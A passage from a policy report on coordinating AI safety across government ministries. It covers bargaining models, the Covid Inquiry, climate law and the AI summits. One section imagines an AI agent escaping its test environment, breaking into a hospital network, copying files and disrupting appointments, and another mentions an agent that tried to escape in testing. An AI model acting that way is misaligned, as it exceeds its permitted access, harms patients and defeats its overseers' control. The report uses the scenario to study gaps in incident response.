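| Voluntary guidance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Compulsory incident reports | −2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Constant monitoring of agents | 3 | 8 | −4 | 7 |

The technology ministry blocks compulsory reports because they would burden AI companies. The health ministry blocks monitoring because hospitals would have to pay for it. Each ministry is sensibly protecting its own interest, but the only option that hurts nobody is voluntary guidance, so they adopt it and gain 2 when they could have gained 7.

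A payment could make monitoring acceptable to all three ministries. If the interior ministry paid the health ministry 5, monitoring would leave the three with 3, 3 and 1, and each would be better off than under the guidance. Scharpf and Mohr call this bargaining. In positive coordination, the ministries would also try to improve monitoring itself, perhaps by setting up one service for all hospitals. If that saved 2, the total would rise from 7 to 9.

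To find such a saving, the health ministry would have to reveal what monitoring really costs. But a ministry that wants compensation has a reason to exaggerate its costs. Scharpf and Mohr see this as the main difficulty of positive coordination, because ministries have to be open with each other to find joint solutions but can gain from secrecy when they bargain.

Vetoes become more damaging as more ministries take part. If a ministry's proposal is equally likely to help or hurt each of the others, independently, and any ministry it would hurt vetoes it, the proposal has a one in two chance of acceptance with one other ministry, one in four with two, and one in 32 with five.

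Scharpf and Mohr also ran computer simulations in which every player's choice affected all the others. They scored the result from 0, the worst possible total, to 1, the best. From a random starting point, when players could only veto, the score rose by an average of 0.13 with four players, 0.02 with eight, and not at all with twelve. When players could also compensate those who objected, it rose by 0.28 with four players and 0.07 with eight.

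The gains were much larger when the players started from the worst possible position, because few of them had anything to protect. This may be why ministries cooperate more easily after a disaster than before one. A veto system also handles slow deterioration badly, because a single ministry that still prefers an old decision can keep it in place. AI policy is especially exposed to this, because a rule that was adequate for last year's models can become inadequate without anyone changing it.

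In games with eight players, two or three who planned together and compensated the rest achieved two-thirds to three-quarters of the best possible score. Including all eight in the planning would have achieved more but taken far more work. If each ministry has three options, three ministries have 27 combinations to compare, while eight have 6,561.

These numbers come from random payoffs, and real ministries do not affect each other in every decision, so the numbers are a poor guide to the size of the gains. They still support having two or three ministries design AI safety policy and using money to win over the others.

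### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the lead department

Britain's health department was the lead department for pandemics when COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (July 2024) judged the lead-department model "fundamentally unsuited" to whole-system emergencies, which place demands on all of government at once.

The Inquiry gave several reasons. A pandemic can cause social and economic crises that a health department has no means of handling. Coordinating every other department is too large a job for one that also has its daily work to do. Coordination also involves disputes that a health department cannot settle. For example, it would have to direct the Home Office to get health facilities at the border, and the Treasury might object to the cost of financial support for people who had to stay at home. The UK government must also work with the governments of Scotland,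 Wales and Northern Ireland, which a department at the centre of government can do more easily.

According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, before the pandemic nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with Emma Reed, the official whose work covered health protection and pandemic preparedness. Officials had created many groups and sub-groups, but important measures still had no owner.

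The Inquiry recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments, help them correct problems and refer serious ones to a single cabinet-level committee. The prime minister or deputy prime minister would chair the committee.

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role but kept the lead departments. It argued that responsibility should stay with the body that best understands a risk and has the relationships to deal with it. It had set up the committee, but the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chaired it. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* treated the decision to keep lead departments as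 a rejection.

The Inquiry has the better argument on disputes between departments, because medical knowledge doesn't give a health secretary the power to overrule the Treasury. But its evidence also includes failures at the centre of government. The government had abolished the ministerial sub-committee on threats and hazards, which left no ministers regularly overseeing one of the country's greatest risks. In Wales the First Minister had overall responsibility for emergencies, yet the Inquiry called the system beneath him "labyrinthine". Welsh auditors had complained in 2012 that accountabilities were unclear, and little had improved by 2020.

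A 2022 government review found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for new kinds of crisis, and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Putting the centre of government in charge would therefore settle who has authority, but officials would still need to know who does what.

### Homeland security and the Brexit department

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush put Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, in charge of a small White House office to coordinate homeland security across agencies. Ridge had access to the president but did not control the agencies' budgets. Congress then created the Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003 and merged 22 agencies.

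*The Disaster after 9/11* compares the Department of Homeland Security with two alternatives, White House control and power sharing between agencies. It judges the new department dysfunctional, understaffed and underfunded, and finds that the merger displaced the existing missions of the agencies it combined. Many critics thought the department's greatest failing was that it did not connect the intelligence agencies. The CIA and the FBI stayed outside the department, so the merger did not remove the division that mattered most to these critics.

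In *Constructing Homeland Security* (2011), Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne asked whether a shared idea, suitable institutions and organised support held homeland security policy together across fields as different as border control, public health and computer network security. They called the result "anemic" because officials in these fields did not develop a strong common purpose, the new Department of Homeland Security had limited influence over them, and few outside groups had a stake in the policy as a whole.

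AI safety could have the same weakness. Banks care about cyber-attacks, doctors about faulty diagnoses and civil rights groups about discrimination, but few organisations would campaign for a coalition that covers all three. The American case cannot prove that a looser arrangement would have worked better, because the government did not try one for long.

From 2016 to 2020, Britain's Department for Exiting the European Union was a line department that had to coordinate its equals. In Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*, Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra argue that it struggled because a line department can never direct its peers. They think the centre has to run anything that affects the whole of government, with the prime minister's authority.

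Events partly support them. The department's top official moved to the Cabinet Office in 2017 to advise Prime Minister Theresa May, who took formal control of the negotiations the next year. But ministers continued to resign over her policy, and the House of Commons rejected her agreement three times in 2019. The move to the centre gave the negotiators a clearer line to the prime minister, but it did not enable her to settle the dispute among politicians who wanted different things.

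### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose a foreign company is testing an AI agent. The agent leaves its test environment, finds an unpatched server and enters the network of an English hospital. It copies files, and the hospital's appointments system fails. No criminal or foreign state sent the agent.

On 12 October 2026, the British government described who might respond to such an event. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the culture and digital department (DCMS), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute would work together on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a cross-government programme on cyber defence. Jarvis, Narayan and the cyber minister at DCMS would jointly lead the use of advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems.

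This was an improvement on March, when Narayan was asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI, and he described the institute's research but named no coordinating body. But the October plans still left several tasks in the hospital case without a clear owner.

| Task | Who would probably do it | Owner named in the October plans |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the break-in | The hospital or its IT supplier | None |
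| Trace it and advise the hospital | NCSC | Shared by DCMS, NCSC and the institute |
| Explain the agent's behaviour | AI Security Institute, with the developer | Shared by the same three |
| Decide to disconnect hospital systems | The hospital | None |
| Make the developer stop the agent | The institute or a minister could ask | None |
| Pay for repairs and delayed treatment | The hospital, at first | None |
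| Answer to parliament | Any of four or more ministers | None |

A break-in could take a long time to detect. Neal Swaelens, head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent in an Australian government health portal. The AI Security Institute might not hear of a break-in quickly either. When Narayan was asked in March how the institute systematically received information about incidents in critical infrastructure, Narayan pointed to its cooperation with developers and did not mention a formal reporting channel.

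Once the hospital raised the alarm, the NCSC would be the natural body to call. Parliament's research office, POST, describes it as leading Britain's defence against states, criminals, "hacktivists" and insiders. These threats are all human, but the NCSC's usual methods should still help against an AI agent, which can enter through the same unpatched server as a criminal. The trade body techUK notes in *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* that the NCSC had seen AI used in real attacks, but never to enable a new kind of attack. The NCSC would still need the institute to judge whether the agent might copy itself, hide or try again.

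The next decision is whether to shut anything down. The hospital can disconnect its own systems, though this might delay treatment. Nobody named in the October plans could order the developer to stop the agent. The prime minister can take central control of the response to any emergency, but one failed appointments system would probably not justify it. The plans named no single person to decide at any level between the hospital's managers and the prime minister. Officials would probably adapt their routines for ordinary attacks on hospitals, and this might work well if the agent caused no further damage.

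The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could improve what the government learns after AI incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers proposed an amendment on 19 October to help them find out how such incidents happen, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November.

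Jack Miller of the company HelmGuard doubts that the new clause goes far enough. The clause lets the government gather information about incidents that result from a loss of oversight or control of an agent, but "you can't lose oversight you never had" (Miller, in *Cyber security*). When Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. In the hospital case, the most useful warning could have been an earlier test in which the same agent tried to escape and failed.

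The duty to report may also fall on the organisation that knows least. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, warned that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. The hospital would then have to report an agent it had never heard of, while the company with the full record of the agent's actions might not have to report anything.

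The October Budget included funds to protect hospitals, but the published plans do not identify who would pay to restore one. If the hospital pays from its normal budget, patients elsewhere may lose treatment because of a company's test. Ministers could try to recover the cost from the developer, but that might take years.

MPs would want to question a minister the same week. The health secretary is responsible for hospitals, Jarvis for the cyber defence programme and Narayan for the AI Security Institute. The cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, sits in the House of Lords, so MPs could not question her in the Commons chamber. The foreign secretary is responsible for GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. Each minister could accurately describe one part of the response without accepting responsibility for the whole.

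### What helped coalitions to act

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, the model for Burnham's AI Taskforce, shows how several ministries can work together quickly. The government set it up in spring 2020 in the business department, although the health department led on pandemics. It had money to sign contracts before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Its chair, Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister, and ministers from the departments concerned approved its large purchases. In December 2020 Britain gave its first dose of an approved COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial.

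The taskforce had a shared budget, a small group that could make decisions, an urgent deadline and a prime minister who wanted results. Because it had all four at once, nobody can tell from its success which mattered most. It also had an unusually clear goal, because ministers could count vaccine doses, while AI safety policy has no such simple measure.

These failures help distinguish the conditions. In the invented example, the ministries lost the best option because nobody compensated the health ministry, so a shared budget would have been enough to save that option. In the hospital case, naming someone to make decisions is more urgent than providing money, because the first choices must be made within hours. In Germany, the cabinet was unwilling to settle disputes, which encouraged ministries to avoid ambitious proposals.

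Ministers are more likely to compromise if they expect the leader to impose a decision when they can't agree. *Games Real Actors Could Play* (Scharpf, 1994) examines this kind of negotiation within a hierarchy. The leader's power may therefore be useful even when the leader rarely uses it, as long as ministers believe the threat.

There is less evidence about deadlines. The Super Intelligence Force's deadline gives its members a reason to finish, but until their report appears nobody can judge whether haste made it worse. A deadline is probably more useful for a defined task than for a broad review. The British government's cyber coordination centre had a defined task when it organised internal sessions for staff to find software flaws using AI. They found more than 400, which the government then repaired. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Narayan said a central monitoring service had also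 helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These figures come from the government itself and concern computers it already controls.

The October plan has three ministers lead the search for weaknesses together, but it doesn't name one to make the final decision. It may work while they agree, but if the cyber minister wants to spend the money on hospitals and Jarvis wants to protect defence systems first, neither clearly has the final word. As a more general remedy, a House of Lords committee recommended in November a cabinet minister dedicated to national resilience and a senior official as chief resilience officer, according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. Such a minister could take charge of the hospital incident if the others gave up their claims to lead it.

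The government could fill the largest gaps in its response to AI incidents without creating another body. It could name one minister to direct the response from the first hour and answer to MPs afterwards, give that minister a small emergency fund, and require the AI Security Institute to advise. The prime minister's AI committee could settle disputes the minister could not.

### The risk of overloading the centre

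Coordination from the centre takes up a few people's time. A prime minister who has to settle every argument about AI has less time for everything else, and ministers may stop settling arguments themselves if they can pass them upwards. Staff at the centre also know less about hospitals than health officials do. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* quotes the former Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove as saying that "too much was asked" of the health department early in the pandemic. The same could happen to the Cabinet Office if it led on every risk that crosses departments.

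Burnham has added to this danger by making his reorganised office responsible for devolution and local economic growth as well as AI. Diamond and Luthra support running such subjects from the centre because they affect all of government, but many subjects do, and a prime minister has limited attention to divide among them.

Ministries could partly solve this problem by adopting a rule like the one Britain has used for emergencies since 2025. The Cabinet Office takes a larger role only when a risk could have a catastrophic impact. The UK Government's plans for these risks set out the trigger points at which a risk becomes catastrophic and who may take decisions. Under a similar rule for AI, the health department and the NCSC could handle an incident at a single hospital, and the Cabinet Office could join them if an agent reached several hospitals or nobody could stop it.

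Such a threshold is harder to apply to AI than to a flood. An agent could spread between hospitals within hours, before officials knew that the first two failures had the same cause. Waiting for proof would make the centre take over late, but calling it in for every suspicious failure would overload it again. The government plans one large national exercise a year and chose a pandemic for 2025. An exercise with an AI agent spreading between several hospitals would let ministers test the threshold and find out which of them expects to be in charge before a real incident.

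## What keeps an issue on leaders' agendas after the first alarm?

A head of government who takes up AI safety after an attack or a warning may drop it within months, but a law on testing AI models could take years to pass and more years to enforce. Political scientists have three main accounts of why attention comes and goes. The records on climate change, pandemics and antimicrobial resistance go back further than the record on AI, and they show what governments do after attention fades.

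### Downs and the fading of alarm

Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for long, even if it is serious and nobody has solved it. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which also feels confident that the government can soon solve the problem.
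3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that the arrangements behind the problem benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem gets much less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected this mainly for problems that most people do not suffer from themselves, that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting, or no longer are.

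AI safety has the first two features. Few people have been directly harmed by an AI agent that escaped control, and fast releases benefit developers and their many users. In 2026 the subject was still exciting because incidents kept happening. If companies learned to contain their agents during tests, news coverage would probably fall, even if the models were becoming more dangerous. Burnham's response in November 2026 resembles the second stage. If Downs was right, enthusiasm will weaken when ministers have to delay a popular product or pay for inspectors.

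Downs thought the alarm had some lasting value, because the agencies and programmes that governments create at its height "almost always persist" and often have some effect afterwards. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. President Richard Nixon tried to dismantle it a year after Downs wrote, and the Reagan administration closed it, by then renamed, in 1981. Although the office did not last as Downs expected, most of its programmes continued in another department.

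Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) tested the idea using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a peak decade for these changes. In seven of the twelve areas they could compare with opinion polls, the peak came in the decade of greatest public concern, and in four it came a decade later.

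In five policy areas, activity after the peak averaged 66 per cent more than before it, which supports Downs's claim that an issue does not return to its old obscurity. The true figure may be lower, because the first "decade" in the data covered less than seven years and the last more than twelve. Much of the later activity consisted of replacing existing bodies. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood attribute this partly to the mistakes governments make when they create many organisations in a short time. This pattern may already have begun for AI, since Britain renamed its AI institute after fifteen months and moved it seventeen months later.

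### Kingdon and the short window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why attention so often leads to nothing. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes how Kingdon saw problems, policies and politics as separate "streams". Major change happens only when leaders notice a problem, a workable solution already exists, and the leaders have a motive and opportunity to adopt it. These conditions coincide only during a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone can use them.

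Cairney and Zahariadis write that leaders may give a problem sustained attention only once they know it has a solution. The solution usually has to be ready before leaders take notice, because their attention can shift in a day, while officials and researchers may need years to develop a proposal that is technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to voters and politicians. Successful campaigners therefore prepare a proposal and wait for an event that makes leaders want it.

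Britain in November 2026 fits this account. Ministers could answer the attack on the benefits department with a cyber security bill already before Parliament, but on testing AI models they had only Burnham's proposed international principles. In the United States, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill on compulsory testing in 2025, so a solution already existed when the incidents of 2026 supplied the problem, but the president preferred self-regulation.

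Both explanations come after the event, when the missing stream is easy to identify. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, notes the same criticism of Kingdon, that his account may describe decisions better than it predicts them. Some later researchers have made his account more precise by separating the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from a second window for adopting a policy, in which party numbers and vetoes matter more. According to one revision, the first window usually produces a political commitment rather than a finished proposal, which fairly describes what Burnham announced.

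Signé also describes research by Schiff (2024) on social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI tended to come before attention from legislators when people discussed its economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. Schiff did not study extreme risks separately. If the pattern holds for them, public worry about jobs could put AI on the agenda without doing much for safety.

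### Long stability and sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) tries to explain why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years. In quiet periods, a small group of officials, experts and companies often controls a policy area in what the book calls a "policy monopoly". An institution limits who takes part, and an attractive idea discourages outsiders from interfering. Civilian nuclear power, for instance, long had an image of economic progress and technical skill.

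The monopoly breaks down when people begin to see the subject differently. For example, opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage, and politicians and agencies that had ignored it started to claim a role. A small event can then have large effects, because each new participant attracts others.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) uses crime as an example of how attention to an issue rises and fades. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention then stopped moving together, and specialists took over the issue again. New institutions usually remain after such a burst of attention and can shape policy for years.

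Leaders cannot prevent an issue from returning to specialists. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains that when decision-makers focus on one issue, they have to ignore 99 others. An AI cabinet committee can delay the return, but the prime minister who chairs it will eventually have to spend the time on something else.

In 2026, central bankers, prosecutors and defence officials all took on a part of AI policy. This looks like the start of such a burst. If so, the arrangements governments make now could last long after leaders have lost interest, and ministers who set up a voluntary scheme during the alarm, planning to strengthen it later, might miss their chance. The theory is much less useful for predicting when change will come, because change can follow one great shock or a slow accumulation of small ones.

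According to all three accounts, a leader's attention is temporary. The value of a ministry close to the leader therefore depends largely on what it can obtain, such as a law or a long-term budget, before the leader turns to other issues.

### A law and an independent adviser

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was an attempt to make governments keep returning to climate change. The Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* lists the act's main innovations. The act set a binding target to cut emissions by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050, which Parliament raised to net zero in 2019. It required the government to set limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, for successive five-year periods. It also created the Committee on Climate Change, an independent body that advises on the budgets and reports on progress every year.

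The government must respond to the yearly report and set each carbon budget about twelve years before the period it covers. Ministers therefore have to deal with climate change on fixed dates, even in a year without floods or protests. People outside government can also go to court. In 2022 and 2024, campaigners won High Court rulings that the government's plans for meeting the budgets did not comply with the act.

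These duties outlasted the ministry responsible for them. The government created a Department of Energy and Climate Change in October 2008. Theresa May abolished it in July 2016 and moved its work to the business department. The act and the committee continued, and the fifth carbon budget became law the same month. Sunak created another energy and climate department in 2023.

*The impact of strategic climate legislation* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) draws on interviews with people involved in British climate policy. The interviewees felt that the Climate Change Act had set a clear long-term direction, and most thought it had changed how government handled climate change. They disagreed about whether the act protected climate policy enough from politicians who wanted to retreat.

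The same three researchers also collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the main parties used its analysis, and its influence grew over time. Between 2010 and 2017, members referred to it 718 times, compared with 151 references to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's much larger scientific body. Averchenkova and Fankhauser (2018) found in *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* that members often used the analysis to support demands for more ambitious policy and to hold ministers to account.

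This is good evidence that the committee kept climate change in parliamentary debate, but a speech that mentions a report may change nothing. Fankhauser also had a connection to the committee he was studying, having been a member until 2016. Critics think the committee has too much influence. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, complained in *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021) that the committee's work had spread into ever more areas of the economy and people's way of life.

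British emissions were about a fifth below their 1990 level when Parliament passed the act and about half below it by 2023. Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother (2023) cite several studies that identify the act as a key contributor to the fall, notably by helping to speed up the move to cleaner electricity. The financial crisis, European rules and cheaper wind power also helped, and nobody knows what emissions would have been without the act.

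Other countries have copied the British model. Nearly 60 countries have a law that sets the overall direction of climate policy, according to LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024), and more than 40 have an advisory body, according to the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies*. The results vary. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* reports that Denmark's council seems to have had little influence, because Danish parties commit to climate policy through agreements with one another. An adviser may be most useful where a new government could otherwise easily reverse course.

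In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the British act if her party won the next election. Reform UK also wants to abandon the net zero target. The act has made it harder for ministers to neglect climate change quietly, but a majority in Parliament could repeal it at any time.

A similar law for AI could require an independent yearly report on the most advanced models and a government reply by a fixed date. The AI Security Institute already publishes reports, but ministers have no legal duty to answer them. The climate committee's greatest advantage is that it can tell ministers how many tonnes they are over the carbon budget. An AI adviser would lack this advantage because no measure of AI risk is as widely accepted.

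### An office beside the president

US presidents have tried to keep pandemics on the agenda by having a White House office work on them. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration created a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy. The directorate's staff worked with officials who dealt with war and terrorism, so they could quickly alert the president's advisers to an outbreak abroad.

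The directorate survived the change from Obama to Trump in January 2017, but in May 2018 the new national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it into a larger one that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, later argued that the same experts kept doing the work with less duplication. Beth Cameron, who first led the original office, thought closing it had contributed to the slow American response to COVID-19. They disagree about how much it matters to have a senior official who works only on this issue, and a single pandemic is not enough evidence to settle the question.

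President Joe Biden restored the directorate in his first days in office in 2021 and brought Cameron back to lead it. Congress then tried to make the arrangement more permanent by passing a law in December 2022 that created a separate Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. The office opened the following summer under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired general.

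The new office had a legal basis but still depended on the president for staff. After Trump returned in January 2025, he put Gerald Parker, an experienced biosecurity official, in charge of the subject at the National Security Council. Parker resigned that July. By then, according to news reports, the office Congress had created had no staff. The law still required the office to exist, but Trump could leave it empty without asking Congress to abolish it.

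The contrast with Britain's climate committee suggests that a legal basis alone is not enough to keep an issue on leaders' agendas. The committee works outside the prime minister's office and gives its advice in public, so Parliament and the press would notice if it stopped. A White House office advises mainly in private. Its closeness to the president is very useful in an emergency, but an uninterested president can leave it unstaffed with little political damage. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has the same weakness and also lacks a law of its own.

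### Champions and United Nations meetings

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Like AI safety, it is a technical subject whose worst effects may lie in the future. It rarely produces a single dramatic event, so people campaigning for action against it have relied on well-known people, striking estimates and international meetings.

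Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, warned in 2013 that antimicrobial resistance was a catastrophic threat, and the government published a five-year strategy that year. In 2014 Prime Minister David Cameron asked Jim O'Neill, a former chief economist at Goldman Sachs, to lead a review of the problem. O'Neill was not a doctor, which probably helped him reach finance ministers. His review estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 and cost the world economy $100 trillion in total.

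Politicians and campaigners have repeated the 10 million figure ever since, although some epidemiologists thought the data were too poor to support it. In 2024 the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project published a more careful forecast in *The Lancet*, of about 1.9 million deaths caused directly by resistance in 2050 and 8.2 million in which resistance played some part. A shocking estimate can get leaders' attention before the science is settled, but it may harm the cause if later research produces a lower one. People who publish a single probability of an AI catastrophe take a similar risk.

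O'Neill finished his review in May 2016, and that September the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance. Governments agreed to develop national plans but set no global target for deaths. At the second meeting, eight years later in September 2024, they agreed to cut deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, from about 5 million in 2019. They also sought $100 million to help countries fund their plans and called for an independent panel on the evidence.

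Antimicrobial resistance therefore stayed on the international agenda for longer than most health problems do, and the promises became more precise. But Britain, one of the issue's main champions, made much less progress at home. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in February 2025 that the government had met only one of the five domestic targets in its 2019–24 plan, which was to reduce antibiotic use in farm animals. Drug-resistant infections in people had risen by 13 per cent since 2018, although the plan's target was a 10 per cent fall.

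Part of the problem is that doctors, vets and farmers decide when to use antibiotics, rather than prime ministers and UN delegates, and patients expect treatment. The farming target may have been easier to meet because vets and farm businesses could organise the change and measure it through antibiotic sales. A testing rule for AI could have the same advantage, since only a few companies build the most capable models.

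International attention also did not protect funding. In 2025, within a year of the second UN meeting, the British government ended the Fleming Fund as part of wider cuts to foreign aid. The fund had helped poorer countries track drug-resistant infections for about a decade.

### The AI summits

Sunak began a series of international meetings on AI safety when he invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park. The meetings have continued, but their subject has changed.

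| Summit | Hosts | Place of safety | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | The main subject | A declaration by 28 countries and the European Union; an international scientific report |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments by 16 companies; an agreement to link safety institutes |
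| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France and India | One of several subjects | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; investment announcements |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | One of several subjects, behind access and development | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits; voluntary company promises |

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration, which was unusually direct in warning of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. Six months later in Seoul, companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the meeting in France.

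That deadline had some effect. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and in early 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve with published frameworks. The frameworks gave outsiders a standard to hold companies to, though some were vague. Each company set its own limits and judged whether it had kept to them, and the Seoul commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline or changing a framework later.

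French President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote investment, and US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The British government complained that the statement did not do enough on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. The hosts did not focus the meeting on the Seoul commitments, so companies that had published nothing faced little public pressure.

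India's summit was much larger and gave more attention to countries that want access to AI. Companies promised to share information about how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. Both are useful, and testing in more languages can reveal safety faults that English tests miss. But they are less demanding than the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Burnham's separate plan for a "Manchester Compact" would raise safety at the G20 that November.

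Each host of the AI summits chooses the theme, which helps explain why they moved away from safety. A government that spends money on a summit wants it to serve its own interests. Few countries have companies that build the most capable models, and most have more to gain from investment or access to those models than from rules for a handful of American and Chinese developers. A wider programme also attracted more countries, so the summits may have survived partly because they became less about safety.

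Some of the safety work continued outside the main programme. The scientific report that governments requested at Bletchley, led by Bengio, appeared in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Its subject has stayed the same even as the summits' focus has changed, perhaps because its writers have a defined task and do not need a new host each year. The safety institutes also continued to meet, although in December 2025 they removed "safety" from their network's name and described its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

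### Survival and results

| Arrangement | Years survived, to December 2026 | Changes of government survived | Measurable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Act and committee | 18 | Two changes of main governing party, in 2010 and 2024 | Emissions about half the 1990 level by 2023, with the act as one of several causes |
| US global health security directorate | About two, from 2016, and about four more after 2021 | One, in 2017 | None that anyone can separate from other causes |
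| White House pandemic office | Four in law, but less than two with a full staff | One, in law only | None that anyone can separate from other causes |
| UK plans on antimicrobial resistance | 13 | One change of main governing party, in 2024 | One of five domestic targets met in the 2019–24 plan |
| AI summits | Three | Changes in Britain, the United States and South Korea | Published company frameworks and two full scientific reports, but no binding duties |

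Some of the arrangements faced harder tests than others. Most British parties accepted that climate change was a problem, and only a few members of the House of Commons voted against the climate act in 2008. This agreement could explain both why Parliament passed the act and why later governments kept it. If so, a similar law on AI that one party forced through might not last nearly as long.

The sample is also biased towards survivors. Researchers have written a great deal about the Climate Change Act because it lasted, and other governments copied it for the same reason. Canada's record is less well known. In 2007 opposition parties there passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act against the wishes of Stephen Harper's minority government. The act required ministers to publish plans for meeting Canada's climate target and required an existing advisory body, the National Round Table on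 the Environment and the Economy, to assess them. After Harper won a majority, his government repealed the act in 2012 and closed the advisory body the next year. Like Britain, Canada had a law and an independent adviser, but it lacked Britain's cross-party agreement.

Estimating how often offices, envoys and summit series last would require a full list of those that governments created after an alarm and then forgot, and nobody has one. The five arrangements in the table can show how an issue stays on leaders' agendas or drops off them, but not that statutes usually work or that offices near leaders usually fail.

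An issue can also stay on leaders' agendas without outcomes improving. Antimicrobial resistance had champions, plans and two UN meetings while resistant infections in Britain increased. The increase might have been larger without that attention, but the leaders' meetings did not stop it. Conversely, a rule can keep working after leaders stop discussing it. Few prime ministers think about aircraft inspections, but inspectors still ground unsafe aircraft. The number of summits and speeches is therefore a poor measure of success for AI safety. A better measure would be whether anyone outside an AI company can stop it from releasing a model that fails a safety test.

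## When is it worth moving responsibility to another ministry?

Moving AI safety to a stronger ministry takes up staff time, often just when leaders are paying attention to it. British civil servants call such moves machinery-of-government changes, which include creating, merging or abolishing ministries and transferring duties between them. Britain has unusually good records of what these changes cost, and the best evidence on how long public bodies survive comes from the United States.

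### What a move costs

A British prime minister can reorganise departments without asking Parliament, and all but one new prime minister between 1950 and 2010 did reorganise them. The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) estimated that a wholly new department costs at least £15 million in its first year for extra staff and buildings alone. The institute's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) gives the same starting figure and adds as much as £34 million for lost productivity.

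The £34 million figure assumes that a fifth of the staff work 20 per cent below normal for ten months, as Johnstone (2019) explains in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*. This comes to a thirtieth of a year's pay bill. The researchers called the assumption conservative and applied it to the large business and energy department that Theresa May created in 2016.

In a unit of 1,000 people, the slowdown would affect 200, and each would lose a fifth of ten months' work:

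200 × 0.2 × 10/12 ≈ 33 person-years

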